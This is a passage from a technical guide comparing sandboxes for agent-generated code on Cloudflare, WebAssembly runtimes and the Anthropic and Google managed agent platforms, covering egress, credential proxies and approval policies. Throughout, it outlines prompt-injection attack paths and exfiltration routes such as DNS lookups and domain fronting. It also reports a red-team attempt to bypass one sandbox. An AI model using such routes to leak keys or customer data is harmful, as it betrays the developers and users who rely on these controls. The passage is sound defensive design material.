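Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code* describes two kinds of sandbox that the company offers for code an agent writes. Containers are full Linux systems, each in its own microVM. Dynamic Workers are isolates that a developer's Worker creates at runtime. Cloudflare opened Dynamic Workers to all paying Workers customers in March 2026.

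Varda and colleagues recommend Dynamic Workers for agents that write a short program to carry out several steps, instead of calling one tool at a time. On Cloudflare, the spreadsheet company could start the model's program like this:

```js
const sandbox = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-11-01",
  mainModule: "analysis.js",
  modules: { "analysis.js": modelCode },
  env: { SHEET: sheetReader, RATES: rateReader },
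  globalOutbound: null,
  limits: { cpuMs: 50, subRequests: 5 },
});
```

The `env` line gives the program two objects. The company wrote their functions, which run in its own Worker, outside the new isolate. `globalOutbound: null` blocks all direct network access, so the program can get exchange rates only through `RATES`. The last setting uses Cloudflare's *Custom limits* to stop the program after 50 milliseconds of processor time or five requests to other services.

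The developer can build a customer's identity into such a function. In an example from Cloudflare, the parent Worker creates a storage object with a prefix that contains the customer's number. When the program in the sandbox requests `settings`, the developer's code can add the prefix before it looks in the real storage. The program then cannot refer to another customer's data. If the function accepted a customer number from the program, a hidden instruction could make the program supply another customer's number.

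Some programs need ordinary web access, for instance because they use an existing library. For these, Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a gateway, which is developer code that receives every outgoing request. It can check the destination, add a password or key, log the request and forward it. As with the proxy in Anthropic's container command, the program never holds the key, but the gateway doesn't require the developer to control the operating system.

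By default, Cloudflare gives the new isolate the same network access as its parent, which usually means the whole internet. A developer who forgets to set `globalOutbound` therefore gets a program that runs normally but can send data anywhere.

Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises developers to assume that code will use every file, credential and network route they give it. Code within one Dynamic Worker shares memory, so each customer should have a separate one. `load` creates a new isolate each time. `get` can reuse an isolate with the same name, so developers who use it need a different name for each customer.

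### Functions in place of system calls

The sandboxing tools that fail in someone else's container have no use on these platforms. Bubblewrap can't start in an isolate, and there are no shell commands for it to confine. A system-call filter around the Workers process applies to all the customers in it, so it can't give one customer's agent fewer rights than another's. Instead, the list of supplied functions serves as the permission system.

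Functions can express finer rules than a file or network filter. A file rule can let an agent open a database, while a function can return only one customer's rows. Varda and colleagues argue that writing a narrow function is also easier than filtering web requests, because a filter has to account for every header and parameter that might change what a request does. The browser extension ceLLMate has this problem because an agent can still buy through any purchase address missing from the extension's sitemap. With functions, the agent's code can't buy anything unless the developer provides a purchase function.

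The disadvantage is that every permission is now code that someone has to write correctly, and who writes it depends on the platform. On a developer's own server, the runtime's maintainers write the WASI functions, and the developer writes any others and decides what the module receives. In an ordinary Worker, Cloudflare writes basic functions such as the one for web requests, and the developer chooses which storage and services to connect. With Dynamic Workers, Cloudflare still writes the basic functions, but the developer acts as the host for the agent's code and can block or redirect its network access and write the remaining functions. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) describes the parent Worker as a supervisor for the code it starts.

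### Does WebAssembly make agent code safe by itself?

Morph's *WebAssembly Sandbox*, a vendor's guide to isolating agents' code, describes Python in Pyodide as having "no access to the host system" and attributes the sandboxing to WebAssembly itself. When Pyodide runs in a browser, Python indeed can't access the computer's files. But Python running directly in a web page can still use the customer's login to access their account.

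A single broad function can undo much of the restriction that WebAssembly imposes. The agent runtime seal runs its agent loop in WebAssembly, where the loop can make no system calls of its own. But the loop can call a function named `command_run`, which starts ordinary programs outside the WebAssembly sandbox. To limit which files and network addresses those programs can reach, seal's *Agent runtime* describes a second sandbox at the operating-system level. A developer who moved this design to a hosted container might find that the host blocks the second sandbox, as many hosts block bubblewrap.

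The same problem arises with any function that accepts instructions in another language. For example, a function that runs any database query it receives lets the agent do everything the database account can do. A developer reviewing an agent's permissions should therefore check what each function accepts as well as how many functions there are.

Broader claims for WebAssembly need similar care. In TFiR's *How WebAssembly Delivers Browser-Grade Security at the Edge*, Matt Butcher and Ari Weil present WebAssembly's security model, combined with Akamai's own protections, as the way to secure programs that run in thousands of locations. Both are vice-presidents at Akamai, which sells WebAssembly hosting. WebAssembly does have an advantage over containers, because a module doesn't make system calls directly to the shared kernel, as a program in a container does. But this advantage holds only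 if the host functions are narrow and the runtime has no serious bug. WebAssembly has less of an advantage over microVMs, which don't share a kernel.

### What agents can no longer run

Varda and colleagues call the need to write JavaScript "the only catch" of Dynamic Workers compared with containers. The platform also accepts Python and WebAssembly, but short programs load and run more slowly in them. Varda and colleagues argue that language matters little because models write JavaScript well. This is convincing for a new twenty-line script, but much less so for a coding agent that has to install an existing project, compile it and run its tests. Those jobs require Git, compilers and package managers, which need a file system and the ability to start other programs. Cloudflare supplies a library for searching and editing stored files, but it can't run a project's existing tools.

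WebAssembly has a similar limitation. Developers can compile many languages to it, but they must rewrite any program that starts child processes, because WASI has no function to start them. Python packages that contain native code need a special build.

*Running untrusted code on Cloudflare*, a comparison by Lumenize, which uses the platform, gives a memory limit of 128 MB for an isolate and up to 12 GB for a Linux sandbox. It reports that isolates start in milliseconds and Linux sandboxes in two to three seconds. Varda and colleagues claim that isolates start about 100 times faster than a typical container and use 10 to 100 times less memory. They gave round figures rather than a benchmark, and those figures predate Cloudflare's (2026) September announcement that its containers now start six times faster. Isolates probably still start much faster, but a developer shouldn't rely on the exact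 ratio.

Startup speed can affect containment. When a sandbox is slow to start, developers are tempted to reuse it for several tasks, which leaves files and processes from one task in place for the next, as in Lambda's warm starts. An isolate that starts in a few milliseconds can serve one request and then be discarded.

### Akamai's Agent Sandbox

Akamai, another company with a worldwide network of servers, launched a competing product in October 2026. According to *Akamai launches AI inference & agent sandbox tools* (Lagonsin, 2026), the agent runs on Akamai Functions, the company's serverless service, and the code it writes runs in a separate WebAssembly sandbox. The sandbox limits the code's processor use, memory, outgoing connections and access to the system. Because the two are separate, the code can't simply read the agent loop's memory, which might hold keys and other customers' requests.

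Akamai supplies the sandbox as an open-source component of Spin, so developers can inspect the component's code, although Akamai still runs the service beneath it. Spin is a framework for WebAssembly applications that uses Wasmtime, and Akamai acquired its maker, Fermyon, as DevClass' *Akamai buys Fermyon for Wasm-based serverless functions* reported. In Spin applications generally, the developer lists the outside addresses that each component may contact. If Agent Sandbox works the same way, Akamai writes the basic functions and the developer sets the network permissions.

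Cosmonic also sells WebAssembly sandboxes for agents. Intellyx's *Cosmonic* notes that these sandboxes can run on any cloud or on a customer's premises. A company that runs them on its own machines keeps control of the kernel and the network, but must also update them.

### The eight controls in WebAssembly and isolates

The middle column assumes that the developer runs the WebAssembly runtime. If a hosting company runs it instead, the developer may be unable to change some of these settings. For logging, Cloudflare lets developers attach a Tail Worker, a separate program that receives the logs of each run.

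| Control | WebAssembly module with WASI | Dynamic Worker in a V8 isolate |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Not applicable to the module; settable for the host program around it | Not applicable to the code; Cloudflare's filter around the process is fixed |
| Dropped privileges | Settable through the list of host functions | Settable through the functions the parent Worker passes in |
| File limits | Settable through directory handles; no files by default | Fixed for the machine's disk, which is out of reach; settable for stored data through functions |
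| Egress control | Settable through host functions and address checks; closed by default in Wasmtime | Settable through `globalOutbound`; usually open to the internet by default |
| Resource limits | Settable for memory and instructions; host functions need their own limits | Settable for processor time and requests; memory fixed by Cloudflare |
| Credential placement | Settable: host functions can hold the keys | Settable: the parent Worker can add keys to requests |
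| Per-session reset | Settable: a new instance for each run, though files in writable folders remain | Settable: a new isolate for each run, though data saved through functions remains |
| Logging | Settable: host functions can record each call | Settable: the gateway can record requests, and a Tail Worker can collect logs |

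## What can a developer configure on a managed agent platform?

On Lambda, in a web page and on Cloudflare Workers, the developer writes the agent loop and the host controls the layers beneath it. A managed agent platform can run the loop as well. The developer sends it a configuration that specifies a model, instructions and tools, and the platform calls the model, starts a sandbox and carries out the tool calls. This saves much engineering work, but the developer can change only the settings the platform offers. How much those settings cover depends on who runs the loop and who runs the sandbox.

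### Separating the loop from the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) explains how the company designed Claude Managed Agents, the platform it launched in April. Anthropic's engineers first put the whole agent in one container, including the harness (the loop that calls the model), the session log and the shell where the model's code ran. If the container failed, the session disappeared. The engineers also struggled to diagnose failures, because the container often held a customer's data and they couldn't simply open a shell in it. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside their private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

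The shared container also ran the model's code alongside the credentials. An injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens there could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Narrower token permissions would have helped, but Anthropic objected that this relies on guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

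Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the container. The loop calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the loop reports an error to the model and can start another. The session log is separate from both, so if the loop crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last event.

The platform also keeps credentials for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools out of both the loop and the sandbox. MCP is a common standard that many agents use to connect to outside tools and data. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault, a store for secrets, and contacts the service. For Git, the platform uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and to set up later pushes and pulls. Anthropic says that the agent never handles this token, but doesn't explain what stops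 other programs in the sandbox from reading it when Git uses it. A developer should therefore still limit the token to one repository.

Sessions also became faster because the model can start without waiting for a container, and the median time to the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%. Anthropic gives no comparable measurement for security, but code can't read a token that isn't on its machine. A misled model can still misuse the token by calling the tool that relies on it.

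The loop and the sandbox now communicate only through messages, so they can run in different places. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German news article, lists the three arrangements Anthropic offers.

| Arrangement | Loop and session log | Sandbox | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs both | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Host runs the loop only | Anthropic | Developer | Anthropic |
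| Developer runs both | Developer | Developer | Anthropic, or another provider the developer chooses |

### Anthropic's hosted sandbox

When Anthropic runs both parts, each session gets a new Linux container. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes two network modes. In `unrestricted` mode, code can contact any host except those on a general safety blocklist. In `limited` mode, it can contact only the hosts that the developer lists. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, the default is `unrestricted` for environments created through the API and `limited` for those created through Claude Studio. The same agent may therefore have different network access depending on how the developer created the environment, even if they never touched the setting.

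The list of allowed hosts accepts host names but not paths or ports, so it can't restrict an agent to one repository on a code-hosting site. To have the platform install packages in advance, the developer must turn on `allow_package_managers`, which gives the agent access to a set of sites for several programming languages. Anthropic can change the set, which includes GitHub, where anyone can create an account and receive data. A developer who needs only Python packages could instead list the two Python hosts and have the agent install the packages during the session.

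Claude's web search and page-fetching tools run on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox, but in `limited` mode the same list of allowed sites applies to them and to code in the sandbox. If the developer adds a news site so that the agent can read its articles, code in the sandbox can contact that site too. The platform's hosted sandbox has no setting that lets only the page-fetching tool reach a site while keeping the protection of `limited` mode.

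The security company Pluto Security tested the service from the inside in April 2026. Its *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the testers listed only one host, `api.github.com`, but a token in the sandbox included six more. These included Anthropic's own servers, one of them a staging server for unreleased software, and the error-reporting service sentry.io. None of the six appeared in the configuration that the API returned. Anthropic may have changed this since, but the finding shows why developers should test their host lists.

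The restriction withstood three attempts to bypass it. The testers removed the proxy settings, tried to connect directly to public addresses, and tried to reach the cloud provider's internal metadata service, which can provide credentials. A filter outside the container also dropped traffic to private network addresses, which could prevent an agent from using an internal database.

### Keys the agent can use but not read

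Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how a developer can supply keys for ordinary command-line tools and web services. The sandbox holds only a placeholder in an environment variable. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key. The developer can restrict the replacement to certain hosts and to a request's headers, where most services expect a key.

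The restriction to headers is worth setting because the proxy otherwise also replaces placeholders in request bodies. An injected instruction could then make the agent post the placeholder as a comment on an approved site, and the proxy would replace it with the real key, which would be published in the comment.

Some programs don't work with placeholders. AWS's tools, for example, use the secret to calculate a signature for each request, and a signature calculated from the placeholder is wrong. Other programs exchange a key for a temporary token. The proxy changes only outgoing traffic, so the new token arrives in the sandbox, where the agent can read it. Anthropic advises developers to do the exchange themselves and put the token in the vault.

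### Approval of tool calls

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings a developer can choose from for each tool. With `always_allow`, the tool runs immediately. With `always_ask`, the session pauses until the developer's application approves or refuses the call, however long that takes. With `auto`, Anthropic's server decides whether to run the call, refuse it or ask for approval, based on the tool's input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has requested. The built-in tools, including the shell, default to `always_allow`, while tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`.

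Under `auto`, the application can't override a refusal. The setting is also risky for companies that pass their customers' messages to the agent. The server treats anything in a user message as the user's intent, so a hostile customer can make the server more likely to allow an action by requesting it. The server refuses some dangerous calls no matter who requests them, but Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for tools that such customers shouldn't be able to use without review.

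These policies don't cover custom tools, which run in the developer's own application. The agent sends a request, and the application determines whether and how to carry it out. This gives the developer more control over custom tools than over any other part of the hosted platform. Custom tools also run outside the sandbox, with whatever permissions the application has.

### What stays fixed when Anthropic runs both parts

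The developer can't choose the kernel or the isolation technology. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's platform isolates the agent with gVisor and runs it as root, with no seccomp filter. The testers considered this deliberate, since gVisor makes such a filter redundant. This setup is reasonable protection for Anthropic's machines, but as root the agent can read any key the developer leaves in a file in the container.

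A sandbox has up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. Anthropic keeps the transcript of each session until the developer deletes it, so a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic doesn't cover the hosted service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service is also ineligible for the agreement that US health organizations need under the privacy law HIPAA. Developers can't remove either restriction with network rules or vaults.

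### Google's opposite default

Google's Managed Agents API also runs both the loop and the sandbox, but its sandbox starts without network access. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the developer opens access by listing domains, and even then the sandbox can reach only public addresses by default. If the developer forgets the network setting, the agent can't install packages, so the mistake is easy to notice. The same mistake is harder to notice on Anthropic's API, where the agent works normally but can send data almost anywhere.

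Google's sandbox holds no general credentials for the developer's cloud project. If the developer attaches a folder from Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service, the sandbox receives a token limited to that folder. The platform sends an MCP server's credentials only to that server. For other services, the developer decides which credentials to supply. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* warns that the agent may use any credential it can access, and recommends short-lived credentials with few permissions. These Google documents describe nothing like Anthropic's placeholders.

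The two services also differ in what they keep between sessions. Anthropic gives every session a new container, even when sessions share a configuration. Google keeps an environment's files and installed packages for seven days after the last interaction, so an environment in daily use can last indefinitely. Several agents can also share an environment if the developer gives them its identifier. This is useful for long projects, but instructions or programs that one agent leaves behind can affect the next. A developer who wants a clean start has to use a new environment.

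The table compares the two services when the provider runs everything.

| Property | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Linux container; gVisor, in Pluto Security's April test | "Isolated Linux sandbox", technology not named |
| Network at the start | Open through the API, limited through Claude Studio | Closed |
| Credentials | Vault for MCP servers; placeholders for environment variables | Tokens limited to attached storage; MCP credentials sent only to their server; others supplied by the developer |
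| Lifetime | New sandbox for each session; transcript kept until deletion | Environment kept for seven days after its last use |
| Approval | Three policies, set for each tool | General advice to supervise the agent and check its output |
| Outside the developer's control | Harness, isolation, maximum memory and disk, package-site list | Harness (Google's Antigravity), isolation, standard seven-day timer |

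Google's default network settings are safer, and Anthropic documents finer control over keys and approvals. These differences are little evidence of how strong the isolation is, because they come from the companies' descriptions of their own products, and Pluto Security tested only one of those products.

### Moving the sandbox back to the developer

Anthropic added self-hosted sandboxes in May 2026. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the developer runs a program called a worker, which retrieves waiting sessions from Anthropic. Claude still runs on Anthropic's side, but when it requests a shell command or a file, the worker carries out the request locally and returns the result. The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the developer doesn't have to open the company's network to incoming internet traffic.

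Running the worker on a machine they own gives developers back most of the controls that depend on the operating system. They can choose the machine's kernel and run the worker in the hardened Docker container described earlier, behind their company's firewall.

In exchange, the developer loses some protections. Anthropic no longer replaces placeholders with keys, so a developer who wants this has to run a proxy. Sessions also no longer get a new container automatically. In Anthropic's introductory example, one worker runs continuously in a single directory, and the file the agent writes remains there afterwards. A developer who uses only this setup could let one session read another's files, as can happen in a warm Lambda function. Anthropic also documents ways to launch separate sandboxes.

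The web tools still run on Anthropic's servers, where neither the developer's firewall nor the environment's list restricts them. To restrict them, the developer has to limit them to certain domains or turn them off. Because of this separation, the developer can now let the agent read a site through the fetching tool while blocking the sandbox's own access to it.

The worker holds a key that identifies it to Anthropic. The agent's commands may be able to read that key if they run under the same user account as the worker. Anthropic tells developers to keep their main API key off the machine, because tool calls could read it there.

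Many developers who choose a self-hosted sandbox will use one from another company. Anthropic lists eleven platforms that have their own guides, including E2B, Cloudflare and Lambda MicroVMs. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Cloudflare supplies sandboxes, outgoing-traffic controls and browser access. In such cases, "self-hosted" means only that Anthropic isn't the host, and the developer is again limited to the settings that the hosting company offers.

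AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes such a setup, which gives each session its own MicroVM. When a session starts, Anthropic notifies an address in the developer's AWS account. A small Lambda function checks the notification's signature and starts the MicroVM. A worker inside it collects the tool calls, and the MicroVM stops when the session ends. Each session therefore starts in a clean environment, unlike sessions that share a single worker.

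As with any MicroVM, the network is open to the internet by default. AWS keeps Anthropic's main API key out of the machine, but the machine's role lets code inside it fetch the worker's key. Unless the developer separates the worker from the agent's commands, an injected instruction could presumably make the agent fetch that key. A developer who copies the example gets strong isolation between sessions but still needs to restrict network access and protect the worker's key.

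Other companies have adopted the same division. In September, Cursor began letting customers run its cloud agents on their own machines. Customers manage the machines, while Cursor still starts and manages the agents (Pertschuk, *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*).

### Moving the loop as well

A company with a self-hosted sandbox still has no control over the session log, and Anthropic's vault holds the company's MCP credentials. On November 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a version of Claude Managed Agents that lets customers run everything except the model on their own infrastructure. It is in private beta, open to customers who request access. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) says the customer operates a server, its database and the workers that run the agent's tools. Model requests can go to Anthropic, to a cloud provider that offers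 Claude, or through the customer's own gateway.

The customer now decides how long to keep the session log and who can read it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that customers can also store credentials in their own secrets manager and send the log of every tool call to their existing monitoring software. This control creates new opportunities for mistakes, because sessions stay in the database until someone deletes them, and the customer has to install updates and write the firewall rules.

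*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) reports, based on the product's documentation, that each request to Anthropic's own API carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. Developers can't remove these identifiers, although the server doesn't send them to other providers. If a safety classifier declines a request, the server by default lets Anthropic answer with a different Claude model, but the customer can turn this off. Vonk hadn't run the product, so this is evidence about its documented design rather than its behaviour.

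The larger limit is that the model still runs outside the sandbox, so everything the agent reads goes to the model's provider, including files, command output and database results. A firewall around the sandbox can stop code from uploading a file, but it can't keep the contents from the provider once the agent has read them.

Developers can also run both the loop and the tools with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents. The SDK starts a copy of Claude Code as a separate process, which Anthropic says has its own shell, working directory and session files on disk. By default, then, the loop and the tools share a machine, much as they did in Anthropic's original container. A developer who chooses the SDK for greater control has to build the separation that Managed Agents already includes.

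Developers gained another choice of host in December, when AWS began running a preview of Claude Managed Agents on Amazon Bedrock, its service for using AI models, as 界面's *Anthropic推出Claude Managed Agents预览版，支持在AWS环境中运行自主AI智能体* (2026) reported. This changes which company runs the agent, but the developer still doesn't run the agent loop.

### One agent on two platforms

Suppose a shop wants an agent to check for late deliveries every morning before anyone is at work. The agent must read orders from a private database, get their delivery status from one parcel carrier and write a report. The shop doesn't want the agent's code to read the carrier's access key or contact any other outside service.

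On Anthropic's hosted platform, the network part takes a few lines:

```yaml
name: late-deliveries
config:
  type: cloud
  networking:
    type: limited
    allowed_hosts:
      - api.carrier.example
```

The shop puts the carrier's key in a vault, restricts it to the same host and lets the platform insert it only into request headers. This works if the carrier accepts a plain key, but the shop needs another method if the carrier requires signed requests.

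The database is harder to connect because the sandbox can't reach private addresses. One solution is to run an MCP server inside the shop's network, which Anthropic contacts through an encrypted tunnel. Anthropic offers these tunnels only as a research preview. Tools from an MCP server also default to `always_ask`, so unless the shop changes that policy, the agent will stop at its first query and wait for someone to approve it.

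A custom tool is simpler. The shop writes a function, `late_orders`, that takes no arguments and returns the order and tracking numbers of overdue parcels. It runs in the shop's application, which connects to the database through a read-only account. The agent never receives the database password and can't write its own queries.

On Google's platform, the shop lists the carrier's domain, but according to the documentation, the sandbox cannot reach a private database by default. The shop could put a password-protected MCP server on the public internet, but this would expose a new system to attack. It would be safer to export the overdue orders to a Cloud Storage folder each night and attach that folder. The sandbox's token would then give access only to the export, although the data may be a few hours old.

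Protecting the carrier's key also takes more work on Google. If the shop puts the key in the sandbox, the agent's code can read it. The shop could instead run a small MCP server that holds the key and looks up parcels, and list that server's address in place of the carrier's.

| Requirement | Anthropic's hosted platform | Google's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders from the private database | Custom tool in the shop's application | Nightly export to an attached folder |
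| Contact only the carrier | `limited` mode with one host, though Anthropic may add its own | List with one domain |
| Hide the carrier's key | Vault, if the carrier accepts a plain key | A server run by the shop that holds the key |
| Run unattended | `always_allow` or `auto` for the built-in tools | No documented approval step to adjust |
| Start clean each morning | Automatic with a new session | New environment for each run |
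| Prevent the agent from sending order data to the carrier | No setting | No setting |
| Keep order data from the model's provider | No setting | No setting |

In the second-to-last row, both platforms control which host the agent contacts, but not what it puts in the request. An instruction hidden in an order's delivery notes could make the agent copy other customers' details into a message to the carrier. The shop can prevent this only by writing a narrower tool that accepts a tracking number and returns a status. With such a tool on Anthropic's platform, the shop can remove the carrier from the list and give the sandbox no network access. For the final row, the shop can only share less data, as `late_orders` does by leaving out names and addresses.

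Moving Anthropic's sandbox into a Lambda MicroVM would let the shop connect it directly to the database through a private network, but it would probably make the credentials less safe. A database client usually uses the password to calculate its reply to the server's login check, so a placeholder wouldn't work and the real password would have to be in the MicroVM. The shop could limit the damage with a read-only account. For this task, though, the custom tool gives the agent less power and doesn't require the shop to manage any machines. A self-hosted sandbox makes more sense when the agent has to build and test software that needs many internal systems.

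### The eight controls in the three arrangements

The table uses Anthropic's service as the example. In the two right-hand columns, the developer owns the machine that runs the sandbox. A developer who rents the sandbox from another company is bound by that company's limits instead.

| Control | Anthropic runs both | Anthropic runs the loop only | Developer runs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Fixed: gVisor, in Pluto Security's test | Settable | Settable |
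| Dropped privileges | Fixed for the sandbox, where the agent ran as root in the same test; settable for which tools it has | Settable | Settable |
| File limits | Settable for what the developer attaches; largely absent inside the sandbox | Settable | Settable |
| Egress control | Settable by host name; open by default through the API | Settable in the firewall; the web tools need separate limits | Settable in the firewall, along with the destination of model requests |
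| Resource limits | Fixed: up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk | Settable | Settable |
| Credential placement | Settable through vaults, except for programs that can't use a placeholder | Settable: the vault still serves MCP tools, but other keys need the developer's proxy | Settable: the developer's own secrets manager can hold the keys |
| Per-session reset | Fixed: a new container for each session | Settable: the developer has to start a new sandbox | Settable: the developer has to start a new sandbox |
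| Logging | Fixed: Anthropic records each step; the developer can read or delete the record | Fixed for Anthropic's session log; settable on the developer's machine | Settable: the log is in the developer's database |

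## Can network and credential controls replace control of the runtime?

Hosted platforms hide the operating system to different degrees, but most still let the developer control requests after they leave the agent's environment. An egress proxy forwards requests only to approved destinations. A credential proxy, often the same program, adds keys to requests as they pass through. Narrow cloud permissions limit what a key can do, and a tool gateway approves or refuses each tool call. Most of these controls still need the host's help, because they work only on requests that pass through them.

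### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the shop whose agent checks for late deliveries each morning now runs the agent's commands in a sandbox from Vercel, a hosting company that puts each sandbox in a microVM. The agent needs a parcel's status, and the carrier expects a secret key in the `Authorization` header.

Docker's *Credentials* lists the settings such a proxy needs: which traffic to match, which header to write and what value to put there. The shop gives Vercel the carrier's host name, the header's name and the key. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel's firewall then handles a request.

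1. A program in the sandbox opens a connection to `https://api.carrier.example`. It has no key.
2. The host redirects the connection to the firewall, which runs outside the microVM. The program needs no proxy settings.
3. Before encryption begins, the program sends the name of the host it wants in plain text. The firewall checks this name against the shop's list and refuses the connection if the name isn't there.
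4. The firewall answers in the carrier's place, with a certificate that the sandbox has been set up to trust. The program now has an encrypted connection to the firewall.
5. The firewall decrypts the request and writes the key into the header.
6. It opens a second encrypted connection, to the real carrier, and forwards the request.
7. The carrier's reply returns through the firewall to the program.

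As with Anthropic's vaults, the agent can use the key but can't read it. The carrier's reply could still expose the key, for example if the carrier had a test page that repeats the headers it receives.

A custom tool such as the shop's `late_orders` avoids the decryption in steps 4 and 5 because it runs outside the sandbox and makes the request itself. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends either method. The developer has to write a tool for each service, while a proxy works with almost any program that makes web requests.

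### Closing the other routes

Developers usually send a program's traffic through a proxy by putting the proxy's address in the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but this works only if the program uses them. According to Anthropic, common tools such as `curl`, `pip` and `git` do, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them by default. Since version 24, it uses them if the developer also sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`. Hostile code can bypass the proxy if the network has another way out.

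Someone therefore has to close the other routes. `--network none` does this for a container on the developer's own machine. In a cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that lets the agent contact only the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy variables then fails to connect. The developer can fix this by redirecting its traffic to a transparent proxy, which accepts connections from programs that aren't configured to use one. This requires administrator rights over the network, which a hosted container usually lacks, so the host has to do it.

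Programs can also send data out through address lookups. When a program looks up a name such as `stolen-data.attacker.example`, the attacker's name server receives the data in the query. Vercel filters lookups against the list of allowed domains, but its *Sandbox firewall* warns that programs can look up any name if a developer allows only ranges of numeric addresses and no domains. Tuttle lists other gaps that have defeated network restrictions, including empty lists that allowed everything and a trusted package service that attackers used as a relay.

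Most accounts of these proxies come from the companies that sell them. Pluto Security's test of Claude Managed Agents is some outside evidence that the design can work, because removing the proxy settings didn't open a direct connection.

### A certificate that the sandbox trusts

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can read little more than the host name, which a program can misuse through domain fronting. The program sends an approved host name in plain text but a different one inside the encrypted request. If one provider serves both sites and doesn't compare the names, the request reaches the unapproved site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such mismatches, but its firewall doesn't prevent them by default.

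To read the request, the proxy has to impersonate the destination. Programs accept a website's certificate if an authority they trust has signed it, so the proxy needs its own authority, and someone has to add that authority to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could impersonate any website to that sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes creating a separate authority for each sandbox and keeping the private key outside the sandbox.

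Cloudflare's sandboxes trust this certificate authority automatically. In Cloudflare's ordinary containers, the developer has to add it, for example with `sudo update-ca-certificates` (Cloudflare, *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth*, 2026). Programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities need separate configuration.

Once the proxy can read requests, the developer can write rules about paths and methods, but these are easy to get wrong. On Vercel, a rule might add the carrier's key only to `POST` requests under `/v1/`. Other requests to the carrier still go through without the key. To block them, the developer must add a final rule that refuses everything the earlier rules didn't match.

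Both companies let developers change the rules while a sandbox is running. For example, a developer can give an agent network access to install packages, then remove it before the agent opens private files.

The table shows who can meet the two requirements on each kind of platform. The certificate entries for containers and Lambda are inferred from the developer's control over the image or package.

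| Platform | Traffic that can't avoid the proxy | Trusted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own server | Developer | Developer |
| Someone else's container | Host, unless it offers network rules | Developer, if they build the image |
| Lambda function or MicroVM | Developer, through a VPC whose only exit is the proxy | Developer, in the package or image |
| Vercel or Cloudflare sandbox | Host; the developer writes the rules | Host |
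| Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents | Host; the developer lists hosts and supplies keys | Host |
| Web page | Developer, through CSP, with gaps | User or the user's employer |
| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | Whoever supplies the network functions | Not needed if those functions receive whole requests |

Requests are simplest to inspect when the agent's code runs in an isolate. Cloudflare's gateway for Dynamic Workers, for example, receives each `fetch()` request before encryption, so it doesn't have to decrypt it. A managed platform can also use the developer's network. AWS lets customers attach AgentCore Runtime, its agent hosting service, to a VPC, where their own rules control what the agent can reach.

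### Permissions that the service enforces

The service that receives a request checks the credential's permissions, so they apply whatever route the request took. Narrow permissions are therefore the only one of these controls that requires no support from the agent's host.

Runtime controls matter most where a proxy can't hide the key, as with AWS's request-signing tools. A developer can reduce the risk of an exposed key by using a workload identity token, which proves a program's identity. The program exchanges it for an access token that expires quickly. Cloudflare points out that many services don't accept identity tokens, so the developer may have to build the exchange. The agent can still misuse the access token until it expires.

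Some services offer only broad permissions, but a proxy can enforce narrower ones. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the proxy refuses every request except `GET`, the method for reading a page. This prevents most changes but not theft, because a `GET` request can carry stolen data in its address.

Anthropic's GitHub proxy allows finer control than a list of host names. It serves Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines at Anthropic. Git inside the virtual machine uses a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the user's real one. According to Anthropic, the proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it blocks branch deletions and tag pushes.

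The proxy also blocks all requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, which breaks commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue`. Anthropic gives no reason, but a GraphQL request is harder to check because it specifies the operation in its body instead of its URL. The proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can push to, so developers need GitHub's branch protection for that.

Cloud sessions have a similar proxy for other keys. As a side effect, storing a key for a host generally lets sessions contact that host even if the network setting would otherwise block it.

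### Rules for each tool call

A gateway can check an agent's tool calls before they reach the tools. AWS released one such system in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its gateway compares each call with rules that the developer has written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for placing these checks outside both the agent and its tools, because a misled model can't be trusted to enforce its own limits and checks scattered across many tools are hard to review.

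Suppose the shop lets its agent refund delivery charges of up to 20 euros:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
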